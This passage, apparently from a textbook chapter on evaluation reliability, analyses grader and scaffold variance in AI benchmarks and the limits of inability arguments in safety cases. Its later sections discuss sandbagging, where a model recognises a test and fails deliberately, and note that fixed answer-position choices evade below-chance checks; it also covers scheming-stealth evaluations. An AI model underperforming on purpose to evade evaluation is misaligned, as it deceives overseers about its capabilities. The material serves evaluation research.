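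Rotation also made the ranking more stable. With five gradings per question, a single grader picked a different top model from the full panel in 51% of resampled evaluations. This fell to 33% when a grader was drawn at random for each answer, 27% when all five graders marked one attempt, and 20% with rotation. Rotation does better than having all five graders mark one attempt because it uses the same number of gradings to cover five attempts.

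By contrast, on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions scored from 1 to 5, task variance (0.005 to 0.034) was far below grader variance (0.13 to 0.52). Every session uses the same scoring criteria with a different patient profile, so the tasks differ little in difficulty. The ranking was more stable than on MT-Bench, and four of the five graders produced the same order.

Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient grader on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, so evaluators can't measure a grader's leniency once and subtract it from its scores on every benchmark.

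### Human and AI graders of Chinese examination essays

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared AI and human graders on 120 essays from 30 students of Chinese. Each student wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two experienced examiners and seven AI models scored every essay from 0 to 6.

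With two tasks of each type and two graders, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for the human graders and 0.71 for the AI graders. The AI graders differed less from one another in overall leniency, which doesn't affect the students' ranking, but disagreed much more about individual essays. Their student × task × grader component, which includes random error, was 0.31 for stories and 0.40 for emails, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 for the human graders.

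Testers often report only the correlation between two graders' marks for the same task. This correlation treats the tasks as fixed, and for the AI graders it was higher for emails (0.65) than for stories (0.54). When Song and colleagues treated the tasks as random, the reliability of one grader's mark on one task fell to 0.29 for emails and 0.39 for stories, which made emails the less reliable task type.

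For emails, adding a second AI grader to a panel of one person and one AI grader made the panel less reliable. A simple average gives the two AI graders two-thirds of the weight, so including a noisier grader reduced the weight of the better one. The Spearman–Brown formula can't predict this because it assumes that graders are interchangeable. Weighting the graders by their precision would avoid the problem.

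The gap between 0.81 and 0.71 is uncertain because the study had only 30 students and two human graders. The AI graders, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to o1 and Gemini 2.0, are now several generations old. The findings on how reliability changes with the choice of tasks are likely to stay valid longer than the comparison between human and AI graders.

### Measured preferences depend on the format of the question

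Researchers who study the possible welfare of AI models ask the models what they prefer, for example whether they would accept being shut down. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested how far the answers depend on the format of the question, or the "instrument". Hung put 15 outcomes to eight models in five formats, five times each. In one format the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted that choice. Two more tested how large a penalty, described in numbers or in words, the model would accept to earn points. In the fifth, the model gave an exchange rate between outcomes.

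Three of the models, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers or refusals to stay in the analysis. Hung put the scores from each format on a common scale and estimated these components for the other five models:

| Component | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.188 | Models in general prefer some outcomes to others |
| Outcome × format | 0.312 | The format changes the order for all models |
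| Model × outcome | 0.028 | A model has its own preferences, whatever the format |
| Model × outcome × format | 0.196 | A model's own preferences change with the format |
| Chance | 0.328 | The same question gets different answers |

The last two rows before chance contain all the differences between models' preferences. The share of these differences that changes with the format is 0.196 / (0.196 + 0.028), or 87.6%. Noise in the scores would produce some change even if the format had no effect, but in 200 simulated studies without any format effect, this share averaged 28% and never exceeded 44%.

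The generalizability coefficient for a model's preferences over the 15 outcomes is therefore low:

0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196 / 5 + 0.328 / 25) = 0.35

Doubling the number of repeats would raise the coefficient only to 0.38, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. This projection is very rough because it depends on the model × outcome component, which is small. If the effects are normally distributed, a 95% interval for that component means the number of formats needed could be anywhere from about 15 to several hundred.

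The five formats are also not independent draws. Scores from choosing between outcomes had a correlation of 0.99 with scores from predicting that choice, and the two formats based on costs had a correlation of 0.86. The choice format showed no clear agreement with the cost formats, with correlations of 0.01 and −0.29. Adding 33 more versions of the choice format would produce a high coefficient without showing whether the preferences hold in any other format.

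The results vary by outcome. The coefficient was 0.89 for whether a model wants to keep human oversight, but the same variance components imply that a study with one format and five repeats would reach only 0.63. The estimated difference between models was zero for deletion of the model's weights, loss of memory, reduced computing power and leaving a distressing conversation. With only five models, the study could not separate differences in their preferences from the effects of format and chance, so the models may still differ.

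### What agreement among graders can't reveal

All the grader components above come from differences between graders, so they don't include mistakes that every grader makes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, where a bias shared by the whole panel becomes part of the panel's average and rotating the graders doesn't remove it.

Position bias is a simple example. Suppose graders compare answers from two equally good models, and every grader has the same tendency to prefer the first answer. If model A's answer always comes first, answer order is a hidden facet, and A will win more than half of the comparisons. The graders will agree on A's win rate, and adding more of them will narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

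This kind of bias can matter even when it explains very little of the variance. Messing had AI graders compare the political leaning of two answers, varied the order of the answers, and found that order explained 0.5% of the variance. If about half of the choices go each way, their variance is 0.25, and 0.5% of that means an answer is chosen about seven percentage points more often in one position than in the other. Varying the order cancels this effect on average, but a fixed order would give one model the whole advantage.

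Evaluators can find position bias by swapping the order of the answers, but they need evidence from outside the panel to find a shared misunderstanding of what makes an answer good. *Knowledge without Wisdom* compared sixteen language models' ratings of mathematics lesson transcripts with trained observers' ratings and with a measure of how much each teacher's pupils had learned. The models agreed with one another more than with the observers. Keeping only the lessons on which three models gave the same rating often made the ratings match pupils' learning less well.

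The study also split the variation in squared error, measured against pupils' learning, into components. The choice of model explained about 7% and the choice of prompt about 2%, although the interval for prompts reached 58%. The larger components were interactions involving the lesson. When the analysis kept the direction of the errors, the combination of lesson and rating criterion explained more of the variation, so the models tended to be wrong in the same direction about the same lessons. Part of the mismatch doesn't come from the graders, because estimates of a teacher's effect on learning are noisy and a single lesson is weak evidence about a whole year. Even so, the results show that a panel can agree closely while its ratings track pupils' learning poorly.

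Disagreement among graders is more informative. Messing had AI graders judge which country each of 50 political answers favored and compared their verdicts with the majority vote of nine people. The graders tended to be less accurate on answers where their verdicts varied more, with a correlation of −0.68 between variance and accuracy. An evaluator with limited time for human review could start with the answers whose verdicts varied most, but would still need to check some of the unanimous ones to find errors the graders share.

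Reliability statistics from a single grader are even less informative. Zhu's paper on classical test theory, which is separate from *CyclicJudge*, showed this with the 180 short answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had checked for ten elements each. The usual reliability coefficient for such data, KR-20, measures how consistently the ten elements rank the answers. It was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. A perfect grader would therefore also have received about 0.52, so that figure is not evidence that the model graded poorly.

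Consistent mistakes can increase a reliability coefficient. The model accepted 10.4% of the missing elements and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so its marks were too high. Independent errors would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the model's errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which made the elements look more consistent and raised the coefficient again.

The Livingston–Lewis method, which estimates the accuracy of pass/fail decisions, has a similar weakness. At a pass mark of five elements, it gave 0.81 for the model and 0.78 for the correct verdicts, while the model's decisions were right 93% of the time. The method estimates whether an answer would pass again with ten different elements, so it doesn't measure how often the model's decisions on the original elements are right.

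Where correct verdicts exist, Zhu recommends calculating each statistic for them too, and reporting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. An evaluator without correct verdicts can at least vary the wording of the grading instructions, since grader variance cannot be estimated from one grader with one prompt.

### Why the largest source of error differs between studies

Some of the differences come from the tasks themselves. A program can mark MMLU without error, so question difficulty adds variation to the scores but graders do not. Graders matter more when they have to judge whether a refusal is safe enough or a therapist is warm enough. Tasks that resemble one another, as on MindEval, account for less of the variation.

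The scoring method can change the result even when the subject stays the same. In the experiment on political leaning, Messing first had graders rate single answers on a five-point scale. Differences between answers on the same topic made up 72% of the variance, and general differences between graders made up 2%. When the graders instead chose the more conservative of two answers, the share from answers fell to 13% and the share from graders rose to 21%. Anand found the opposite pattern on MT-Bench, where comparing pairs of answers nearly eliminated the graders' disagreement about which systems were better. The two studies measured different things, so neither result shows that comparisons are more or less reliable in general.

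The range of conditions matters at least as much. Messing's paraphrases of one instruction explained almost none of the variance on AILuminate, while Hung's five question formats accounted for most of the differences between the models. Hung's formats changed what the model had to do, as well as the wording. A variance component describes only the conditions tested, so a finding that prompts have little effect applies only to prompts as similar as the ones in the study.

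The percentages have different denominators. Messing's 43.8% is a share of the variance of an average over 141 tasks, the 94% in *CyclicJudge* is a share of the variance of one model's average with a single grader, and Hung's 87.6% leaves out chance and everything the models have in common. The percentages also depend on the scale. On AILuminate, the task × grader share of single gradings rises from 44% to 87% when Messing analyzes log-odds instead of probabilities. To plan a new test from published components, an evaluator therefore needs the variances themselves, on the same scale and for similar tasks and conditions.

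## What studies of scaffolds and agents have found

The models in Messing's MMLU test answered questions directly. An agent also needs a scaffold, which can suit some models better than others. When it does, adding tasks improves a ranking of models only up to a limit.

### Why more tasks stop helping

Suppose every model attempts the same n tasks in the same s scaffolds, and a program marks the results. Differences in task difficulty and in the general quality of the scaffolds cancel when models are compared, so the generalizability coefficient is

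Eρ² = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task) / n + σ²(model × scaffold) / s + σ²(remainder) / (n × s)]

The remainder contains the three-way interaction and chance. As n grows, the two terms divided by n shrink to zero. The model × scaffold term isn't divided by n, so it stays, and the coefficient approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold) / s]

In the earlier automatically marked benchmark, the variance was 0.50 between models and 2.00 for the model × task interaction and chance combined, and 20 tasks gave a coefficient of 0.83. If there is also a model × scaffold variance of 0.20 and every model runs in the same scaffold, the coefficient falls to 0.63 with 20 tasks. It would be 0.69 with 100 tasks, and the maximum with any number of tasks is 0.71. Adding a second scaffold would raise that maximum to 0.83. An evaluator with only one scaffold can't detect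 the problem, because the variance between models then appears to be 0.70 and the 20-task coefficient 0.88.

Hardy and colleagues estimated such ceilings for the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose tasks include web browsing, customer service and reproducing scientific results. The data contain 29,923 pass/fail attempts at 1,117 tasks. For ranking models, the coefficient ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and adding unlimited tasks would raise it by at most about 0.10 on any benchmark. Adding tasks alone could bring only two benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode, above 0.75.

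Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks, had the lowest value. Unlimited tasks would raise its coefficient only from 0.148 to 0.153. By the formula, that ceiling means the model × scaffold term is about 5.5 times the variance between models. Reaching 0.75 would take about 17 times as many scaffolds.

That projection is fragile because Online-Mind2Web has only two scaffolds. Its 23 model–scaffold pairings cover 13 models, which implies that ten models ran in both. The data are evidence that these two scaffolds rank models differently, but they provide little information about other scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also calculated an inter-scaffold reliability, which is the expected correlation between models' results on the same tasks in two randomly chosen scaffolds. It was 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.00 to 0.58) and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.63 to 0.95). Most of the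 benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with one written for that benchmark, so two general-purpose scaffolds might agree more closely.

### Where the variance lies on an agent leaderboard

To learn more about scaffolds than any single benchmark could reveal, Hardy and colleagues also fitted one Bayesian model to all nine benchmarks, with effects in log-odds. Squaring its estimated standard deviations gives these variances:

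| Component | Variance | Share of total | Role in ranking models tested alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 6.00 | 31% | Cancels |
| Task | 5.81 | 30% | Cancels |
| Task × scaffold | 1.06 | 5.5% | Cancels |
| Scaffold | 0.62 | 3.2% | Cancels |
| Benchmark × scaffold | 0.48 | 2.5% | Cancels |
| Model | 0.61 | 3.1% | True differences |
| Model × task | 0.77 | 4.0% | Error that more tasks reduce |
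| Remainder, with chance | 3.29 | 17% | Error that more tasks reduce |
| Model × benchmark | 0.27 | 1.4% | Error that more benchmarks reduce |
| Model × scaffold | 0.13 | 0.7% | Error that more scaffolds reduce |
| Model × benchmark × scaffold | 0.30 | 1.6% | Error that more benchmarks or scaffolds reduce |

The last three components make up less than 4% of the total, but together they are larger than the variance between models. More tasks on the same benchmark reduce none of them. With unlimited tasks, the highest possible coefficients are:

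| Benchmarks | Scaffolds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.88 |

Spreading a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks therefore helps when the claim is about agent tasks in general. Hardy and colleagues project that moving from one benchmark to nine would raise the coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75 with no extra tasks. The full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost about $8,100 and still give a coefficient of 0.71.

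These figures assume that all models run in the same scaffolds. On many leaderboards, each developer submits its own scaffold, so the scaffold's general quality no longer cancels out when models are compared. With nine benchmarks and a different scaffold for each model, the same components give a ceiling of 0.41 instead of 0.76. The scaffold component is so uncertain that this ceiling could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.71.

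Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that the task × scaffold component is larger than the model × task component. Changing the scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves while leaving its total score about the same.

Hardy and colleagues checked their estimated model effects against results on four other agent benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of the leaderboard scores. The estimated effects had the higher correlation on all four benchmarks, but each benchmark shared only 6 to 20 models with the leaderboard, and none of the four differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

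These coefficients all describe the reliability of rankings on the log-odds scale. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores on the ordinary scale were substantially less reliable on every benchmark.

### Small average effects and large interactions

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras ran the kind of crossed experiment that leaderboards lack. Six models took four safety benchmarks, which covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the refusal of harmless requests. Each model answered through a direct interface and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored evaluations. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the benchmark explained 15.1%.

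Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points each. The third, the question-splitting map-reduce scaffold described earlier, lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

A drop of that size can account for as little as 0.5% of the variance because single pass/fail results vary so much. If models pass 78% of the time under three conditions and 71% under the fourth, the variance between conditions is about 0.0009 and the variance of single results is about 0.18, so the conditions explain 0.5% of the variance.

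Averaging over models also hides large effects on individual models. Map-reduce, the scaffold behind the opposite changes in sycophancy scores mentioned earlier, lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. These changes average to a rise of one point, so they almost disappear from the scaffold's main effect. They also add little to the interaction, because they concern only 2 of the 96 combinations of model, benchmark and condition. Even if both changes counted in full, they would add only about 0.4% to the explained variance. A small share of variance is therefore weak evidence that a scaffold is harmless for a particular model.

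Part of the effect comes from the question format, because map-reduce often drops the multiple-choice options. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that models scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy when the same questions were open-ended. Llama 4's gain under map-reduce is close to that figure, but Opus's score fell, so the format can't explain the whole effect.

Gringras also calculated a generalizability coefficient for a single safety score that combines the four benchmarks. It was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. A coefficient of 0 would mean the combined score contains no information about which models are safer in general, while 0.879 would mean it ranks them well. The interval is so wide mainly because the study covers few models and benchmarks, and running 60,112 evaluations doesn't make up for that. The study therefore doesn't show that a combined score is reliable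 enough for a release decision, or that such scores are worthless.

Gringras projects a coefficient of 0.51 for a study with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a similar value, 0.50, for tripling the number of benchmarks if they are the only source of error. The projection is uncertain because the coefficient it starts from is uncertain. Under the same formula, a starting coefficient of zero would stay at zero, and one of 0.879 would rise to 0.96.

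The stronger argument for Gringras's advice to test each configuration separately is the 35.6-point gap, which doesn't depend on the coefficient.

### Changing the scaffold compared with repeating the run

A difference between two scaffolds may be due to chance if each model ran only once in each. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared the differences between scaffolds with the differences between repeated runs in the same scaffold. They ran seven models in three coding scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix.

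On the 45 hardest tasks, each of the three scaffolds came first for two of the seven models, and two scaffolds tied for first on the remaining model. Averaged over the models, no two scaffolds differed by more than 1.5 points. Changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold.

The large differences occurred in particular pairings of model and scaffold. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set of about 445 remaining tasks. Some of the model's responses had hit a length limit, and OpenCode did not continue them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, and it led in both runs. On the larger set, its lead was only 1.8 points. The advantage may be specific to hard tasks, or it may be partly luck, since it is the largest of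 21 such comparisons. Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks would reveal a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

Liu and Han's results seem to conflict with the large task × scaffold component on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. A large component implies that changing the scaffold should alter more outcomes than repeating a run does. The most likely explanation is the choice of scaffolds. Liu and Han compared three general coding products on one kind of task, whereas the leaderboard includes specialized scaffolds and tasks as different as booking flights and reproducing published results. Neither finding can be assumed to hold in the other setting.

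Scaffolds also made little difference on *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organizing scattered information. Scaffold averages ranged from 0.7 points below the overall mean to 0.6 above it, while the nine models' averages spanned 27.2 points. For seven of the models, no two scaffolds differed by more than 2.3 points, and the largest difference was 5.3 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the same model ran three times in one scaffold, its average changed by at most 0.4 points, although its score on a single task typically changed by 5.9.

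*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports a much stronger interaction between model and scaffold on the 63 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work. A Claude model led a GPT model by 7.9 points in the scaffold OpenHands but trailed it by 12.7 to 30.2 points in three others. The 7.9-point lead equals five tasks and could easily be chance. The 38-point swing between the two most different scaffolds is harder to explain by chance, even considering that it is the largest of several swings.

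### Whether the scaffold matters more than the model

Studies disagree on whether the choice of scaffold or model matters more. *How good is your harness?* finds that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the best scaffold helps about as much as picking the best model. In a controlled experiment in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), changing the scaffold shifted the pass rate by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model shifted it by 2.5 to 5.0. But *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the gap between the best and worst of eight models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst of four scaffolds.

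How much models and scaffolds seem to matter depends on which ones a study includes. Models of similar ability will seem to matter little compared with the choice between a basic and an elaborate scaffold. The range between best and worst also tends to grow with the number of models or scaffolds tested. If the effects are normally distributed, eight models will span about 1.4 times as many standard deviations as four scaffolds, so the ratio of standard deviations in the Harbor data is closer to 3.8 than to 5.2.

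These comparisons also leave out the interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026) proves this for experiments in which every model runs in every scaffold equally often. In terms of variance components, changing only the scaffold produces an average variance of σ²(scaffold) + σ²(model × scaffold), and changing only the model produces σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold). The interaction appears in both sums, so which sum is larger depends only on the main effects. A study can therefore find that models matter far more than scaffolds even when the best model changes with the scaffold.

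In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models on τ-bench, a customer-service test, using the four scaffolds that come with it and one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks out of 15, and changed the order of the models. The scaffold explained 2.9% of the variance and the model 0.8%, but with so few data, these shares are weak evidence of which matters more.

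Zhang and colleagues caution that chance differences between single attempts were about as large as the spread they observed, and they interpret only whether scaffolds or models explain more of the variance. Even that order is doubtful, because if the 180 scores were independent and neither factor had any effect, the four scaffolds would still explain about 1.7% of the variance on average and the three models about 1.1%. Using the same tasks throughout probably lowers these figures somewhat, but the 0.8% observed for models is still hard to distinguish from chance.

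### Neighboring ranks on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Even a modest interaction between model and scaffold can make the order of a leaderboard uncertain. A reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 results for 17 models and six scaffolds estimated the standard deviation of this interaction at 3.5 points. If two models are each run in one scaffold, the interaction alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a gap would have to exceed 9.7 points to be significant, even with unlimited tasks and attempts. Running both models in six scaffolds would lower that threshold to 4.0 points.

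Among 17 models ranked by score, intervals that counted only the variation between reruns separated 4 of the 16 neighboring pairs, and the wider intervals separated none.

The choice of tasks alone can make it hard to tell closely ranked agents apart. *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks as a sample and groups repeated attempts by task. In 24 of 25 pairs of agents with adjacent ranks, the scores did not differ significantly. The agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62% and 67%.

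Agents with adjacent ranks are the hardest to tell apart, so a leaderboard could produce these results and still reliably separate strong agents from weak ones. Given these results, though, moving up one place is poor evidence of a better model.

### How much repeated runs of an agent agree

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* varied five settings that an agent's user can change: the information given to the agent, how it reasons, how firmly the prompt asks it to check its work, its time limit and the underlying model. It tested all 432 combinations of these settings, running each one five times on each of four scientific tasks. In three of the tasks, the agent did best by finding and correctly running a specialist model, such as one that predicts how RNA folds.

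On those three tasks, differences between configurations explained 39.4% of the variance among completed runs. Excluding runs that scored barely better than a trivial answer raised this to 46.1%. These shares are intraclass correlations between two runs of the same configuration on the same task, so a single run has a reliability of 0.39 to 0.46. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of five runs has a reliability of 0.76 to 0.81. Reaching 0.90 would take 11 runs at the higher correlation and 14 at the lower.

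Run-to-run noise also varied between configurations. Higher-scoring configurations gave more consistent results, so a single correlation understates the consistency of good configurations and overstates that of poor ones.

Information had the largest effect on all three tasks. Going from no extra information to a full recipe mattered more than replacing the smallest of three Qwen models with the largest. The time limit also interacted with the choice of model. More time raised the completion rate for every model, but it raised the quality of completed answers for the largest model and lowered it for the other two. When the study was repeated with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect and information the second largest.

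These rankings come from three tasks, so they may not hold for other kinds of work. Giving an agent a full recipe also arguably changes the task, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can work out the method unaided shouldn't average over that setting.

### Choosing between the model and the system

*Data*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, treats the combination of model and scaffold, often called the system, as the object of measurement in an agent benchmark. It warns that an ability estimated from such scores partly reflects the scaffold. Using the same data, Hardy and colleagues found coefficients of 0.15 to 0.84 when the object of measurement was the model and 0.94 to 0.99 when it was the system.

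The coefficient for systems is higher because the scaffold effect and the model × scaffold interaction move from error to true differences:

Eρ²(system) = [σ²(model) + σ²(scaffold) + σ²(model × scaffold)] / [σ²(model) + σ²(scaffold) + σ²(model × scaffold) + σ²(task-related) / n]

Here σ²(task-related) combines the model × task and task × scaffold interactions with the remainder. Every source of error is now divided by the number of tasks, so the coefficient can approach 1 as tasks are added. But a leaderboard can reach a high coefficient simply because some scaffolds are better than others, so the coefficient doesn't support a ranking of models.

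For a company choosing a product, the system is the natural object of measurement. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* supports this view, arguing that settings interact too much to be judged separately. Liu and Han likewise conclude that which scaffold is better depends on the model.

Systems have practical drawbacks as objects of measurement. Their number grows quickly. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has results for only 209 of the 702 possible pairings of its 54 models and 13 scaffolds, although some of the missing pairings would make little sense. Systems also change constantly. Liu and Han cite a count of more than two releases a day for popular scaffolds. They also cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant improvement with a fixed model, so a score may still hold for later releases, but an evaluator would have to check.

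The best available prediction for an untested pairing of model and scaffold combines the model's average over scaffolds with the scaffold's average over models. The model × scaffold variance measures how far off this prediction is likely to be. Researchers who compare generations of models, or who expect others to build new scaffolds around a model, therefore need to treat the model as the object of measurement and to have results from the same models in several scaffolds.

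*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* suggests two options. One is to use the same scaffold for all models, which removes differences in general scaffold quality from the comparison but not the interaction between model and scaffold. The ranking is therefore reliable only for that scaffold. The other is to cross models with scaffolds and report the variance components, which requires more runs but also supports claims about models in general.

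In the extreme case, a score contains no information about the model. In a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, an agent downloads trade records page by page, retries failed requests and removes duplicates, but the standard scaffold did all of this itself. On one task, seven models from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5 submitted identical files and received identical scores. The variance between models was zero, so the generalizability coefficient was also zero, and adding more tasks like this one would not have changed it.

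When Zhang and colleagues left these steps to the models, accuracy on the same task ranged from 0 to 1. Under their rule, a benchmark supports a claim about models only if the scaffold lets the models make the decisions the benchmark is supposed to test.

Removing the scaffold's help, however, also meant that the models had to write out the whole cleaned data set themselves. Llama 3.3 70B, which had fetched most of the records in another version of the test, submitted an empty file in this one. Its score of zero reflects this added task as well as its handling of errors. A score from a simpler scaffold still describes the model under one particular set of conditions.

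## What these methods can and cannot add to a claim that a model lacks a capability

A low score shows how a model performed under the tested conditions, but a release decision may require the stronger claim that the model can't do something dangerous. Researchers support such a claim with an inability argument, which *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines as an argument that a model could not perform a dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing else prevented it.

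Suppose the model in the running example scores 3.0 out of 10 on a set of cyberattack tasks, and the threshold for concern is 4.0. With 20 tasks, five scaffolds, two prompts and four graders, the standard error was 0.34 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore 3.0 + 1.645 × 0.34, or about 3.6. Getting from this bound to the conclusion that the model can't carry out such attacks takes four premises:

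1. The tasks represent the threat.
2. The tested scaffolds, prompts and graders stand for those that matter.
3. The errors are random and average out.
4. The danger depends on the model's average score.

### Whether the tasks represent the threat

The task component does not measure how the sampled tasks differ from a real attack. If every task takes place on a small test network, adding tasks gives a more precise estimate of how the model performs on small test networks.

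Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it did badly on tests of stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) asked separately whether the tests captured the right ability, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether the results carried over to deployment. They judged the results moderate evidence that the model lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in deployment. A smaller standard error would have strengthened only the finding that the model did badly on the tests.

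The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires so much stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything.

The object of measurement may also be wrong. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should measure how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, beyond what existing tools allow. A model that fails a task on its own might still supply the one step a person was missing.

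An evaluator can partly answer these objections by choosing tasks that are clearly easier than the real attack but require the same skill. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, includes an invented example with multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems. Science students score 60%, and the evaluator decides in advance that a lower score by the model would rule out expert-level skill at solving such problems. To reason this way, the evaluator needs knowledge of the threat, which variance components don't provide. The tasks also have to be easier for the model, and NIST found that question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to how hard questions were for models.

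### Whether the tested conditions cover those that matter

Misusers can build a new scaffold after the test, and evaluators can't sample from scaffolds that don't exist yet. A new scaffold could greatly improve the model's performance. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute cites research in which better elicitation (the prompts, tools and scaffolds that bring out a model's abilities) improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20 would have.

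Results from one scaffold are closer to a minimum than a maximum for what a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets and repeated submissions in a single simple scaffold, and describes its results as a conservative lower bound. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on Google DeepMind's argument, lists the objection that scaffolds, tools or memory might add stealth that the tested model lacked, and rates it as high in importance and still open.

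The usual response is to limit the claim to particular users and a particular period. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the risk scenario, as well as the scaffolds and tools expected in ordinary use. A claim about a small group with a modest budget can be sound even if a well-funded laboratory could elicit more capability from the model. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that developers justify how long a safety argument stays valid. An evaluator could periodically retest the model in new scaffolds and check whether the scores stay within the range predicted from the scaffold variance.

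### Errors that repetition can't reveal

A standard error covers only errors that vary within the data or that the evaluator has estimated elsewhere. If unclear instructions lower every score by two points, the expected squared error is

variance + bias² = 0.117 + 2² = 4.117

The evaluator would report a score of 3.0 and an upper bound of 3.6, although the model would average 5.0 with clear instructions. More attempts, tasks or graders would reduce only the error variance of 0.117. They cannot correct for weak elicitation that affects all conditions alike, or for a bias shared by all graders.

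Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, can also produce scores that agree closely and a narrow interval. A model that recognizes a test and fails it on purpose does so in every attempt.

Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model might fail on purpose, any number of failed attempts gives only limited evidence that it lacks a capability. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of recognizing the test and deliberately failing every task, and a harmless model would also fail every task. However many failures the evaluator collects, a dangerous model is at least a fifth as likely to produce them as a harmless one. An evaluator who began with a 10% probability that the model was dangerous therefore can't lower it below about 2.2%.

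Evaluators therefore need other kinds of evidence. A second team can try different prompts, tools or fine-tuning, and much higher scores would show that the first team's elicitation was too weak. If scores don't rise much, both teams may still have missed the best method.

On multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can also look for scores below chance. A model that lacks the capability should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right, and a score of 10 would suggest that it could identify the correct answers and avoided them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks the second option scores about 25%, so this check would not detect that it is underperforming.

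Evaluators can also search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises reporting such remarks but warns that their absence does not rule out awareness of the test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a more demanding check on detection methods, in which one team builds models that underperform and another tries to identify them.

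Developers can also rely less on the claim that a model lacks a capability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* finds that many of the objections it lists would defeat a safety argument based only on that claim. They weaken its own safety argument less, which relies mainly on safeguards that limit what the model can do.

### Average against best-case performance

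Even if the first three premises hold, the average may be the wrong quantity. A misuser doesn't average over scaffolds but picks the best one. Suppose an evaluator tests a model once on each of 100 attack tasks in each of five scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 1% |
| 4 | 2% |
| 5 | 36% |
| Average | 8% |

Someone misusing the model with scaffold 5 succeeds on 36% of the tasks, which is above a threshold of 20%. The average over these five scaffolds is 8%, with a standard error of about one percentage point if the results on a task are unrelated across scaffolds. Judged by that average alone, the model would seem safely below the threshold.

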